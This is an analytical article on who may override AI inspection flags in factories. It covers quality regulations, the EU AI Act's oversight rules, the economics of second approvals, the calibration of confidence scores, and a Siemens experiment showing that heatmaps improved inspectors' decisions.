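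An operator who sends a product for rework accepts the flag. eCFR's *Part 820—Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), the US regulation for medical device manufacturers, defines rework as action on a nonconforming product so that it will meet its specified requirements before release. A reworked board needs a new inspection, but the original flag was correct even if the board then passes.

Running an untouched board through the machine again can amount to a hidden override. If small variations between images give a borderline joint a 50% chance of being flagged, it has a seven in eight chance of passing at least once in three more runs. A plant that allows repeat runs should limit them and keep the first result.

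A threshold change alters the verdicts on all later parts, and a bypass sends parts past the station with no verdict. In the running example, the system and the careful checker together miss about 7 of the 50 defective parts in 10,000. With the station bypassed, about 7 defective parts would get through in every 1,450. A bypass therefore needs a substitute, such as manual inspection of every board, and a fixed end. IATF 16949, the car industry's supplement to the general quality standard ISO 9001, requires suppliers to list their inspection devices and other process controls, along with approved back-up methods.

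### Five classes of authority

ISO 9001 gives little guidance on clearing flags. Clause 8.7 of the 2015 edition deals with "nonconforming outputs", which are products that fail their requirements. *8.7 Control of Nonconforming Outputs*, a company manual that follows the clause, lists the options: correct the product, segregate or return it, inform the customer, or obtain authorization to accept it under concession. The company must also record which authority made the decision, according to the text quoted in *Interpretation of ISO 9001:2015 cl.8.7 Control of nonconforming outputs* (2016). But a part with a false flag meets its requirements, so clause 8.7 does not cover it. The most common decision at the station is whether the part conforms, and the company has to work out for itself who may make that decision.

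One workable arrangement has five classes. ISO 9001 does not prescribe them, but they fit its requirements and the distinctions above.

| Decision | Who decides | Evidence | What expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear an imaging artefact | Operator | A look at the part itself shows that the mark isn't there | The decision covers one part |
| Release a borderline part | Supervisor or quality engineer | A measurement against the drawing, or comparison with an approved sample | The decision covers the parts measured and sets no precedent |
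| Accept a part that fails its specification | Review board, plus the customer where the contract requires it | Written reasons why the fault does not affect function or safety | The concession ends at a stated quantity or date |
| Suppress a recurring flag | Engineering | A known cause, and enough flagged parts that proved good on re-inspection | The suppression ends at a set date, or earlier if the product, supplier, lighting or model changes |
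| Release a part flagged on a reserved characteristic | Nobody on the line | A different kind of test, away from the station | There is no standing permission to expire |

Operators should decide the cases they can settle by eye. For example, a reflection disappears when the operator tilts the board. But an operator may not be able to see whether a component has shifted by 0.20 or 0.25 millimetres, even after looking repeatedly, so someone has to measure the shift.

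Rules for medical devices set stricter conditions for a concession. Under the former American rule, reproduced in GPO's *Title 21 CFR I*, a manufacturer had to define who could decide what happened to nonconforming product. Using such product required a documented justification and the signature of the person who authorized the use. MedTech Intelligence quotes a warning letter in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faulted a company for failing to define that authority adequately. According to MedDeviceGuide, the new American rule took effect on 2 February 2026, and nonconforming product now falls under clause 8.3 of ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers.

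In some industries the manufacturer cannot grant the concession alone. IATF 16949 requires a car-parts supplier to obtain the customer's concession before continuing to process a product that differs from the approved one. The company manual on clause 8.7 also includes an aerospace rule that requires approval before a nonconforming product is used, either as it is or after repair.

The evidence needed to suppress a flag depends on the costs of a check and of an escaped defect. If a check costs $5 and an escape costs $500, checking is worthwhile only when at least about 1% of the flags are right. If engineers re-inspect n flagged parts and find them all good, the true share of defects could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence, so they would need about 300 good parts in a row to justify suppressing the flag. The component at the Northern Irish plant with 1,756 false flags and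 no true defects passes this test, with an upper limit of 0.17%. If an escape costs $5,000, the limit has to be below 0.1%, and 1,756 parts are too few. In both cases, the count is reliable only if the people who called those flags false judged them correctly.

Reserved characteristics are those for which even a good checker makes too many mistakes. In the running example, the careful checker releases about five defective parts while saving 195 good ones worth $50 each. Once an escape costs more than about $1,850, scrapping every flagged part is cheaper than letting this checker decide. The true figure is somewhat higher, because a checker who knew the stakes would reject on weaker evidence. But an escaped defect in a brake or an implant can cost far more. The plant can still save some good parts by releasing flagged parts that pass a test with different weaknesses from the camera's, such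 as an X-ray or an electrical test.

### Four hard cases

Suppose dust on the camera lens puts a dark spot in the same place in every image. The operator looks at the first board, finds no spot on it and rightly clears the flag. Clearing the same flag on the next forty boards would also be correct, but it wouldn't fix the fault in the station. The dust could also hide a real defect, so the boards that passed are in doubt too. The operator should clean the lens and re-inspect every board since the last clear image. An operator's permission to clear artefacts could reasonably lapse after a few identical flags in a row, so that somebody has to check the camera.

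An anomaly detector may flag every board from a new supplier because the boards are a darker green than any in its training images, even if they are within every tolerance on the drawing. These flags are false positives, because the specification permits darker boards. The operator cannot tell from the screen that the dimensions are right, however, so a quality engineer should measure the first few. The flags can still be useful, because a drawing covers only the faults that its designers thought of, and an unfamiliar colour could be the first sign of a change in the material. That justifies calling the supplier, but not scrapping the boards.

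Even if the supplier's answer is reassuring, it can be difficult to suppress the flag until someone retrains the model if the anomaly detector gives a single score covering every kind of oddity. A limit high enough to pass dark boards might also pass dark boards with real defects. People may have to inspect the dark boards by hand until then.

A third case is a scratch that will be invisible after assembly. The operator may clear the flag if the specification allows scratches of that size, as Bosch's rules allow small grinding marks. Otherwise the part needs a concession, however harmless the scratch looks, because the operator may not know whether it cuts through a coating that prevents corrosion.

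In *Nonconforming Product*, a set of FDA training slides on the former rule, Gopal says that a company may use some nonconforming products as they are, such as one with a cosmetic defect that does not affect performance. Gopal also quotes the agency's view that concessions should "not become accepted practice", and says that recurring cosmetic defects should be referred to the company's corrective action system. However, referring too many problems would overwhelm that system. If a review board keeps granting the same concession for good reasons, it would be better to change the specification so that operators can clear the flags themselves.

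In the last case, an operator near the end of a rushed shift clears 40 waiting boards in two minutes. Operators may clear artefacts, but at three seconds per board this one had almost no evidence that the flags were artefacts. In the running example, about 32 of the 40 clearances would be right. The others would release seven or eight defective boards, at a cost of about $3,850, while checking all 40 properly would have cost $200. The boards should wait for the next shift unless the delay would cost thousands of dollars. A supervisor's signature would add little if the supervisor was equally rushed.

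### Stopping the line

Toyota encourages workers to stop the line when they find a defect, as part of a principle of its production system called *jidoka*. The principle goes back to Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of the Toyota group, who invented a loom that stopped itself when a thread broke. When a machine or a worker detects something abnormal and stops, a supervisor or another designated person comes at once to help fix the immediate problem, look for its cause and try to prevent it from happening again.

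This authority goes to the person nearest the fault because defects can accumulate while that person waits for permission. A machine that has started to place a component backwards will do the same to every board until somebody stops it. Stopping the line unnecessarily wastes some minutes of production, and the supervisor who arrives can correct the mistake, but a defective part released by mistake may be out of reach by the time anyone notices.

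Stopping the line still needs stronger grounds than rejecting one part. At the $300 to $500 a minute that Good gives for Roper, a five-minute stop costs $1,500 to $2,500, as much as three to five escapes at $500 each. The backwards component would justify the stop within a few boards if later tests would not have caught it, but one doubtful joint would not. This comparison leaves out the main benefit in Toyota's practice, which is that a stopped line forces people to deal with the cause.

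At Roper, the cameras stop the line themselves, so overriding them means restarting it. Whoever makes that decision knows that each minute of checking costs hundreds of dollars. That is a reason to settle, before a stop happens, who may restart the line and what they must look at first.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes the power to override a legal requirement only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply these systems in a way that lets their overseers understand the system's limits and interpret its output. Overseers must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" that output and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

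These duties concern the design and supply of the system. Article 14 does not give any individual worker the right to release a part, and the company still chooses who oversees the system. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result only in remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, so companies can decide whether a cleared flag needs a second approval. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, but Article 14 does not mention the habit of ignoring flags, which is probably the greater danger at a station where four flags in five are wrong. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a critic, Walter, who says too many people see human oversight as a panacea. The experiments on checkers give that objection some support.

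Most factory inspection systems are probably not high-risk. To be high-risk under Article 6(1), an AI system must meet two conditions. It must be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and that product must require a conformity assessment by an outside body. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, clarifies that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

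A camera that checks washing-machine panels for scratches is therefore outside the high-risk rules. A camera that checks medical implants for cracks is a harder case, because a missed crack could injure a patient. But according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a safety component is part of the regulated product or is meant to become part of it. The camera does not seem to meet this condition, because it stays in the factory when the implant is shipped.

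On this reading, the camera is not a safety component of the implant. This narrower reading seems better because Article 6(1) still requires a component "of a product", but it isn't certain. The amended Act could also be read to cover any AI system whose failure would endanger health. In addition, the guidelines are a draft from before the amendment became final, and Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

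False flags are unlikely to make an inspection system high-risk. The European Commission counts false positives as malfunctions, but a malfunction affects this classification only if it endangers people or property. Scrapping a good part normally harms nobody, and purely financial loss does not qualify.

An inspection camera can also be part of a production machine, which is itself a regulated product. The July amendment moved the machinery regulation to a part of the Act's Annex I where only a few of the Act's articles apply, and Article 14 is not one of them. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* gives possible overlaps between the two laws as the official reason. Even a camera that stops a robot when a person enters its cell, one of the draft's examples of a safety component, will fall mainly under machinery law.

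Annex III also lists uses that can make a system high-risk. One is monitoring and evaluating workers' performance, so AI software that rates checkers by their overrides could be high-risk even though the inspection cameras are not.

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of a regulated product. A private company that puts a system into service before the relevant date has to comply only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. So for most plants, company policy and the customer's contract still determine who may override.

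### Operator discretion or a second approval

The argument for giving operators wide discretion has three premises: operators have information the model lacks, they override its flags because of that information rather than out of habit or haste, and waiting for approval would cost more than the mistakes it would prevent.

Operators may have information that the AI lacks. They can tilt a board under the light, feel an edge, or remember that the morning's parts came from a different supplier. People also notice absurd results that an algorithm lets through. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, describes automatic pricing that led to a $23 million textbook, and a mistake that put thousands of products on sale for £0.01. At the online retailer Zalando, algorithms set most prices, but managers monitor the decisions and can override them, according to Huelden, Jascisens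 and colleagues.

A field experiment suggests that such knowledge is real but limited. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha studied a retailer of car spare parts whose merchants could override a data-driven tool's decisions about which products to remove from stock. They found that the overrides significantly reduced profitability overall. The merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining products.

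A likely explanation is that growing products have a short sales history, so the tool had little data to learn from and the merchants' own information mattered more. If so, the merchants had information the tool lacked about some products, but they also overrode it on products where they knew less. Extra knowledge therefore does not explain all their overrides.

A checker's overrides should be more reliable than a merchant's, because the checker can inspect the part and often see whether the flag is right, while the merchant has to guess future demand. But a checker may make hundreds of decisions in a shift and has less time for each. If the pattern from stocking carries over to inspection, checkers would add most when a product is new and the model has seen few examples of it. Their advantage might be smaller than the merchants', since a new product is also new to them.

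Discretion may also help people keep their skills. In *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) draw on two years of workshops and interviews with technology providers and manufacturers in fields including cars, aerospace and coatings. They warn that workers who depend too much on automation may gradually lose the ability to question its decisions, and they recommend clearly defined roles that keep workers in control. Their proposed interface lets users confirm or override each of the AI's labels and shows the corrections on a timeline. The interface is a design concept, so it offers no evidence yet that this control preserves skill or improves decisions.

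The argument for a second approval is that a wrong release costs ten times as much as a wrong rejection in the running example. It assumes that the second person will catch many of the first person's mistakes. Suppose a second, equally good checker reviews all 200 or so parts that the careful checker clears. If their errors are independent, the second checker catches about 4.3 of the 4.75 defective parts among them, which saves about $2,140. The reviews cost about $1,000, and the second checker wrongly scraps about four good parts worth $200 in total, so the plant gains about $940 per batch.

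The two checkers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because both look at the same joint and if one misses a faint defect, the other may well miss it too. The rare-target effect would probably also be stronger for the second checker, because only 2.4% of the parts at that stage are defective, compared with 19% at the first station. In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, a second searcher did not help. At these prices, the second review loses money if it catches fewer than about half of the released defects.

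A second approval for every clearance is much harder to justify where nearly all flags are false. With 99 false flags for every true one, as at the Northern Irish plant, using two careful checkers who make errors independently would be worth the expense only if an escaped defect cost more than about $6,500.

A plant can get most of the benefit by reviewing only borderline parts. Suppose a fifth of the clearances in the running example are borderline, and these include four-fifths of the defective parts that the first checker would release. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the first checker's, reviewing only this fifth would gain about $1,470 per batch, over $500 more than reviewing everything. The exact gain depends on these invented shares, but a review is worth most where the first checker is least sure.

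This depends on operators recognizing borderline parts and sending them to a quality engineer. The spare-parts merchants evidently could not always tell when their own judgement was worse than the tool's. If an engineer takes twenty minutes to arrive and the "false call" button takes a second, operators will also be tempted to treat borderline parts as obvious artefacts. The engineer therefore has to be close enough and free enough to come quickly.

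## What a confidence score and a past error rate mean

A number or colour beside a flag may help operators spot borderline parts to send to a quality engineer, provided they know what it measures. A screen might describe the same solder joint in several ways. An anomaly score of 0.83 measures how unusual the joint looks, while a 19% probability of a defect estimates how often such joints are defective. An orange bar marked "medium" shows the range that one of these numbers falls in. The screen might instead report that 31 of the last 200 similar flags were judged real.

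Yamaha's AI Judgement software gives operators a second opinion on boards that an AOI machine has flagged. Dataweek's *Extending AI assistance in AOI* (2025), a trade article that follows the maker's account, describes a screen with a Good or NoGood verdict, images, tables and a confidence indicator. For soldering defects, the indicator is a heatmap, which colours areas of the image, and an "anomaly index". For other checks, such as reading printed characters, it is a "matching ratio". The article presents neither number as the probability of a defect, so an index of 80 doesn't mean that 80 in 100 such joints are bad, and a 95% match doesn't mean a 5% chance of a wrong component. The software also reports its detection rate and how well it suppresses false calls, but these figures describe its general performance, not the flag on the screen.

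### What a raw score can show

A raw score ranks parts from ordinary to unusual. A plant can give the score further meaning by comparing it with the scores of parts known to be good. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains how a part's rank among those good parts becomes a p-value. If 3 of 199 good reference parts score at least as high as the flagged part, the p-value is (3 + 1) ÷ (199 + 1), or 2%.

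A p-value of 2% means that about 2% of good parts look at least as unusual as the flagged part, not that the flagged part has a 2% chance of being good. A system that flags every part with a p-value of 2% or less has a 2% false-positive rate, as in the running example, where 81% of flagged parts are good.

According to *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, a plant needs a reference set of at least 299 good parts to claim, with 95% confidence, that its threshold flags no more than 1% of good parts. With 150 parts, it can claim only that the threshold flags no more than about 2%. If the plant sets the threshold at the highest score among n good parts, the threshold is too low when all n score below the level that 1% of good parts exceed. The chance of that is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. The calculation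 assumes independent parts, but 299 boards from one batch may share peculiarities.

Heatmaps can mislead even when the coloured area covers a real defect. The same paper tested three detectors on images of very small defects, taken with three optical methods. In 230 of 378 alarms, the spots that raised the score overlapped the defect. But when the test paired each set of spots with the defect location from a different image, the overlap hardly changed in eight of the nine combinations of detector and method. In one combination, it fell from 68.7% of images to 68.0%. The detector seems to have responded to a region where defects often occur, whatever the image showed. On a second dataset, of magnetic tiles, the same swap reduced one detector's overlap from 26% to 6%, so its spots followed the defects. A plant could run this test on its own images before asking operators to rely on the colours.

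### Calibration and the reliability table

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens:

P(part is defective | stated probability is p) = p, for every p.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of ten items, each classified with a confidence of 0.7. The system is perfectly calibrated on them if it classifies seven correctly. Calibration describes groups of parts, since any single part is either defective or not. Even a calibrated score can be useless for sorting parts. If a system gave every flag in the running example a 19% chance of being right, it would be calibrated, but the operator couldn't use the scores to decide which flags to take more seriously.

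Many systems report confidence in their verdict instead of the probability of a defect. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) defines this confidence as calibrated if, for example, 70% of verdicts with 70% confidence are right. A part worth flagging can be 98% likely to be good, but an operator who sees "98%" next to the flag will probably read it as the chance of a defect. The screen should therefore show what the percentage refers to, as in "chance of a defect: 2%".

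To check calibration, a plant needs a set of parts whose true condition it knows. *Socrates Loss* (2026) describes the usual method, which divides the scale into ranges of equal width and compares the average stated confidence in each range with the share that proved correct. Suppose engineers carefully re-inspect 1,000 flagged parts and find that 190 are defective. For the probability of a defect, the reliability table might look like this:

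| Stated probability | Parts | Average stated | Found defective | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 400 | 12% | 12 | 3% |
| 20–40% | 250 | 30% | 25 | 10% |
| 40–60% | 150 | 50% | 33 | 22% |
| 60–80% | 100 | 70% | 45 | 45% |
| 80–100% | 100 | 90% | 75 | 75% |

This system overstates the chance of a defect in every row. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of parts in each row, is 16.8 percentage points. Researchers also use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a defective part counts as 1 and a good part as 0.

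Ranges of equal width are poorly suited to inspection. At the earlier prices, a part is worth flagging if its chance of a defect is above 1% and worth rejecting if it is above 9%. Both limits fall in the first row, so a plant would need narrower ranges there and many more parts to fill them.

Errors within a row can also cancel out, as Lane describes. Suppose the fourth row contains 50 suspected solder bridges, of which 40 are real, and 50 suspected component shifts, of which 5 are real. The observed share is 80% for the bridges, 10% for the shifts and 45% for the whole row. A screen that showed 45% for every flag would pass the calibration check, even though that figure is far too low for the bridges and far too high for the shifts.

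### Recalibration

Recalibration replaces the stated numbers with ones that fit the observed shares. Megahed and Chen (2026), in *Beyond CLIP*, used a method called Platt scaling in five manufacturing case studies, including metal pans, textiles and car-part assemblies. It needs two constants:

ln(new odds) = a + b × ln(old odds).

The constant a moves all the probabilities up or down, and b spreads them out or pulls them together. For the table above, a = −1.2 and b = 1.1 fit well. They turn the average stated values of 12%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% into about 3%, 11%, 23%, 43% and 77%. Recalibration keeps the parts in the same order of probability, so it can't make a system better at telling good parts from defective ones.

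Megahed and Chen tried recalibration because CLIP, a general model trained on pairs of images and text, had given both good and defective parts probabilities near 50%, even in cases where most of its verdicts were right. In four of the five case studies, they recalibrated CLIP and two newer models with only 17 to 25 images of good parts and as many of defective ones. Across all five, the Brier score improved in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and case.

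Recalibration can go wrong when there is too little data, as it did with the metal pans. There were only ten images of each kind outside the test set, so the pans had no independent calibration set. CLIP ranked the pans almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell from 91% to 64% after recalibration because the new probabilities put 28 of the 39 defective pans below the 50% cut-off. Even an accurate system can display very inaccurate probabilities. Jev, one of the newer models, judged all 78 test pans correctly, but its recalibrated probabilities were still off by about 20 percentage points on average.

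### When the defect rate changes

Half of the calibration and test images in these case studies showed defective parts, which is far from the rate on most production lines. A probability that is calibrated on such a set will be much too high in the factory. The reason follows from the rule for updating odds:

odds after seeing the score = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The odds before seeing the score are the defect rate written as odds, and the likelihood ratio is how many times as common the score is on defective parts as on good ones. When half the parts are defective, the odds before seeing the score are 1 to 1, so a stated probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, implies a likelihood ratio of 9. On a line where 0.5% of parts are defective, the starting odds are 1 to 199. Multiplying them by 9 gives odds of 9 to 199, so the same score implies a 4.3% probability that the part is defective.

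An operator who believed the 90% would scrap the part without checking it. At 4.3%, a $5 check is still worthwhile, but scrapping the part unchecked would cost more than releasing it. For a part on this line to have a 90% chance of being defective, its score under the original calibration would have to be 99.94%.

The displayed probability can also be too low when defects become more common, which is the kind of event inspection is supposed to catch. Suppose engineers have corrected the system for a 0.5% defect rate, so it shows 4.3% for this part. If 5% of the parts in a new batch are defective, the odds of a defect before the system checks a part are 1 to 19, and the true probability for this part is 9 in 28, or 32%. An operator who couldn't settle the case by looking would release the part because of the 4.3%, even though rejecting it would be much cheaper.

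If only the defect rate has changed, the plant can correct the score by multiplying the displayed odds by the new defect odds and dividing by the old ones. This assumes that defective parts and good parts each look the same as before. A new type of defect or a change in lighting alters the likelihood ratio, so the plant has to collect new parts and recalibrate. Megahed and Chen note that their images came from fairly stable conditions, so their results don't show how long a calibration would last on a production line.

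Coloured bands have all these errors too and make them harder to notice, because an orange bar looks the same whether it stands for 4% or 32%. They can still save time if their limits match the operator's decisions. At the earlier prices, those limits would be 1% and 9%. A "low" band from 0 to 30% would mix parts that should be released with parts that should be rejected.

### Building a past error rate

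A plant can also ignore the score and count how earlier flags turned out. It first has to define what counts as a similar flag, preferably before anyone looks at the results. It then takes the most recent flags that fit the definition and have a settled outcome, and corrects any verdict that a later test reversed. If 31 of the last 200 such flags marked real defects, 15.5% were correct and the past error rate is 84.5%.

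Two hundred flags are only a sample, and chance alone could have made the count a little higher or lower. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true share. With p as the observed share, n as the number of flags and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

For 31 out of 200, this gives 16.2% ± 5.0 points, or about 11% to 21%, so the past error rate lies between about 79% and 89%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same answer here but fails for small counts. If none of 20 flags was real, it gives a range from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%.

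The result favours inspecting each flagged part carefully. Even the lower end of the interval for the share of correct flags, 11%, is above the 9% break-even point for rejecting a part unseen. The fact that 84.5% of these flags are wrong therefore doesn't justify clearing the next one unseen, though an operator might read it that way.

The interval assumes the flags are independent. If 20 of the 31 real defects came from one bad reel of components on one afternoon, and that reel is gone, the relevant figure is 11 out of 180, or about 6%. That is below the 9% limit, so an undetected cluster can reverse the decision.

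A calibrated probability is a past error rate whose comparison group is earlier parts with the same score. This helps when the two numbers on a screen disagree. Suppose the score suggests a 60% chance of a defect, but 15.5% of 200 similar past flags were real. Averaging the two numbers is not justified. The operator needs to know how many of those 200 flags had a score near this one, and how many of that smaller group were real. If 12 out of 20 were real, the score adds information, but the interval is wide, from 39% to 78%.

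### Choosing the comparison group

Each choice about what counts as similar changes the rate. These invented figures show four possible groups for the same flag, a component that appears to have shifted:

| Comparison group | Flags | Real | Share real | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flags in the plant | 4,000 | 760 | 19% | 18–20% |
| Shifted components, all products and stations | 900 | 90 | 10% | 8–12% |
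| Shifted components, this product and station | 200 | 31 | 15.5% | 11–21% |
| The same, since last week's software update | 24 | 7 | 29% | 15–49% |

The plant-wide figure has the narrowest interval only because its sample is the largest. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that flags for shifted components differ from other flags, as the next row suggests they do. The last row has the most relevant flags, but too few of them to show whether the update made any difference.

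The error rate usually depends heavily on defect type and product, as the contrast between components at the Northern Irish plant showed. Stations may also differ in camera angle or fixture wear. Lighting can change suddenly when someone replaces a lamp, or slowly as the lamp ages. A software update may change which parts the system flags, which can immediately make all earlier flags a poor guide to new ones.

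A plant can use the larger group to make the smaller group's estimate more stable, instead of picking one row. Before the update, 24 of 176 flags in the third row were real, or 13.6%. Since the update, 7 of 24 have been real, or 29%. Engineers might count the older evidence as 50 flags from the new version. The combined estimate is then (7 + 0.136 × 50) ÷ (24 + 50), or about 19%. The number 50 is a judgement about how much the update changed. Engineers who expect a large change should use a smaller number, which moves the estimate towards 29%. The choice of number matters less as new flags accumulate.

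Splitting the data too finely also produces false alarms. Ten defect types, five products and four stations make 200 groups, so 4,000 flags would leave an average of 20 in each. Even if the system worked equally well everywhere, about ten of the 200 intervals would miss the true share by chance, and a supervisor looking for the worst group could mistake one of these for a real problem. It is safer to split where there is a known reason to expect a difference.

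Grouping the flags differently cannot correct wrong verdicts. If operators had cleared half of the 200 flags without looking and judged the rest correctly, the true share of real defects would be about 31% instead of 15.5%. The Wilson interval would not reflect this error, because it accounts only for sampling variation. Displaying the rate could then make the error worse, because a low figure may encourage operators to clear more flags without looking, which lowers the figure further.

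The same weakness affects software that learns from operators. Dataweek reports that Yamaha's software adjusts in response to experts' judgements, and claims that it picks up their best skills and eliminates human errors. Yamaha Motor Europe's *Reducing Workload and Retaining Expertise with AI Inspection* promotes the trained AI as a store of experienced inspectors' knowledge. Averaging many verdicts may remove one person's occasional slips, but if most inspectors miss the same faint crack, the software will learn to miss it too. A detection rate measured against their verdicts will still look high.

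### Two displays

An operator has perhaps a minute to judge one part, so the most useful screen would show the suspect joint beside a good one, name the suspected fault and give the measurement with its limit, such as "shifted 0.24 mm, limit 0.20 mm". Below that, it would show "31 of the last 200 flags like this were real" and explain in plain words that "like this" means the same component and station under the current software. If there are too few earlier flags, the screen should show the count and no percentage. It can leave out the anomaly index, since an operator can't act on it without knowing what share of flags with similar scores are real defects.

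Oppermann and colleagues suggest that when the AI is unsure, such a screen could show similar earlier cases with the labels that the AI and human inspectors gave them. Seeing three almost identical joints, and what happened to each, might help an operator more than a percentage would. Their design concept also has a separate summary screen, where users can rank samples by confidence.

A supervisor needs that kind of summary for a shift or a software version. It should show the number of flags per 1,000 parts, the share of those flags that proved wrong, and the share of cleared parts that later turned out defective, each with its interval and split by product and station. A timeline marking the introduction of new software, lamps and suppliers would help explain sudden changes. A reliability table for each software version would show whether its probabilities can still be trusted.

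The share of flags that are wrong would mislead a supervisor on its own, because it also rises when the plant makes fewer defective parts. The number of false flags per 1,000 parts barely changes when defects fall, so it is a better guide to whether the software has deteriorated.

Some faults become visible only when many ratings are reviewed together. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an AI tool that rated the risk of production incidents at a medicine manufacturer. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. A review of several months of ratings showed that incidents from one site had never received a high rating, although some deserved it. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, and the tool gave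 low scores to reports that lacked familiar words such as "sterile". This tool read text and did not inspect parts, but an image model could fail in the same way on a product missing from its training data, and an operator who sees one part at a time would be unlikely to notice.

### The EU's draft rules for medicines

*Annex 22*, a proposed supplement on AI to the EU's good manufacturing practice guidelines for medicines, covers confidence scores. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, a working group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, an international body for pharmaceutical inspection. The annex applies to AI models in uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

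Pharmaceutical Online reported on 4 November 2026 that Annex 22 was still a consultation draft, with about 1,300 comments. EMA had expected to finish it by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027. The content could change considerably. The draft excludes generative AI and other probabilistic models from critical uses, but EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop on whether and how to allow them.

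Under the draft, a system should, where applicable, log the confidence score for each prediction when the manufacturer tests the model. This clause doesn't cover daily production, and the draft doesn't require the score to be calibrated. A manufacturer could follow it and still have a log of anomaly indexes that nobody can convert into probabilities. Other clauses would help with this. Manufacturers should divide their test data into subgroups where applicable, for example by defect type, equipment or site, with enough data in each for adequate statistical confidence. They should also verify the labels, for instance with several experts or laboratory tests, and monitor the model in operation for changes such as deteriorating light.

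Under the draft, a manufacturer that has tested the model less because a person makes the final decision should monitor that person's consistency, as it would for any manual process, and keep records of the reviews. For critical processes, this may mean reviewing every output.

If a confidence score is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model mark the result "undecided" instead of giving an unreliable verdict. Accepting a part marked "undecided" isn't an override, so a log that records these cases separately from cleared flags shows the model's errors more accurately.

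The draft doesn't define "very low" confidence, and the obvious reading would work badly where an escape costs much more than a false flag. With two possible verdicts, confidence is lowest when the chance of a defect is 50%. A part with a 5% chance of a defect would therefore pass as good with 95% confidence, although at the earlier prices any part with more than a 1% chance is worth checking. A manufacturer should instead set the limits of "undecided" from the costs of the two errors, which could mean having a person check many parts that the model rates as almost certainly good.

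## Whether showing confidence and explanations improves decisions

A display should be judged by the decisions operators make with it, because they can understand every number on the screen and still decide as they did before. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few tests with real inspectors, which took place in 2021 at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The test compared workers who saw only an AI quality score with workers who also saw a heatmap.

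### The Siemens experiment

The researchers asked 56 workers to approve or reject photographs of 200 circuit boards within 35 minutes. Twenty-eight of the boards had a missing, wrong or faulty component. Everyone could compare the boards with a picture of a good one. The AI system had learned from photographs of 200 other good boards, and it scored each new board from 0 to 100 by how closely it resembled them. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the system could make mistakes, but not how often. All the workers saw the score, and half also saw a heatmap that coloured the areas where the board differed most from good ones.

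The main analysis covers 48 workers, 22 with the score alone and 26 with the heatmap. They had worked for almost 14 years on average. In the table, a score below 90 counts as a flag, and the share of good boards rejected is calculated from the other figures.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Good boards rejected | 4.8% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
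| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Correct AI verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards rejected and the share of good boards approved. There were about six good boards for every defective one, so missing one defect lowers the score about as much as rejecting six good boards. The heatmap group scored 7.7 percentage points higher than the other group (95% interval 3.3 to 12.0), and the share of defects it found was 11 points higher (3.6 to 18.4). Both groups took about five seconds per board.

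Workers who saw only the AI's score missed more defects than the AI and rejected more good boards, so they would have done better by following the AI. Workers with heatmaps found as many defects as the AI and rejected fewer good boards, and 73% of them outperformed the AI.

### Which mistakes the heatmaps prevented

Workers with the score alone made about 13 mistakes in 200 boards, and workers with heatmaps made about three. Roughly seven of the ten mistakes avoided were rejections of good boards that the AI had passed. On many production lines, boards that the AI passes never reach a checker, so this part of the benefit would disappear.

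The benefit for correct flags is more relevant to a manual inspection station. Senoner and colleagues report in the supplement to their preprint that the AI flagged 29 boards, 26 of them correctly, and missed two defective ones. These counts and the table imply that workers with only the score released between 17% and 19% of the correctly flagged boards, while workers with heatmaps released about 7%. At the same rates, heatmaps would stop about five more defective parts per batch in the running example, worth roughly $2,500.

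The same rates probably would not apply at the station in the running example. In the experiment, 90% of flags were right, compared with 19% at the station, so the Siemens workers had good reason to believe a low score. Their boards were defective about as often as the parts at the station (14% against 19%), but the score had already separated most of the good boards from the bad ones, whereas at the station the checker has to do that.

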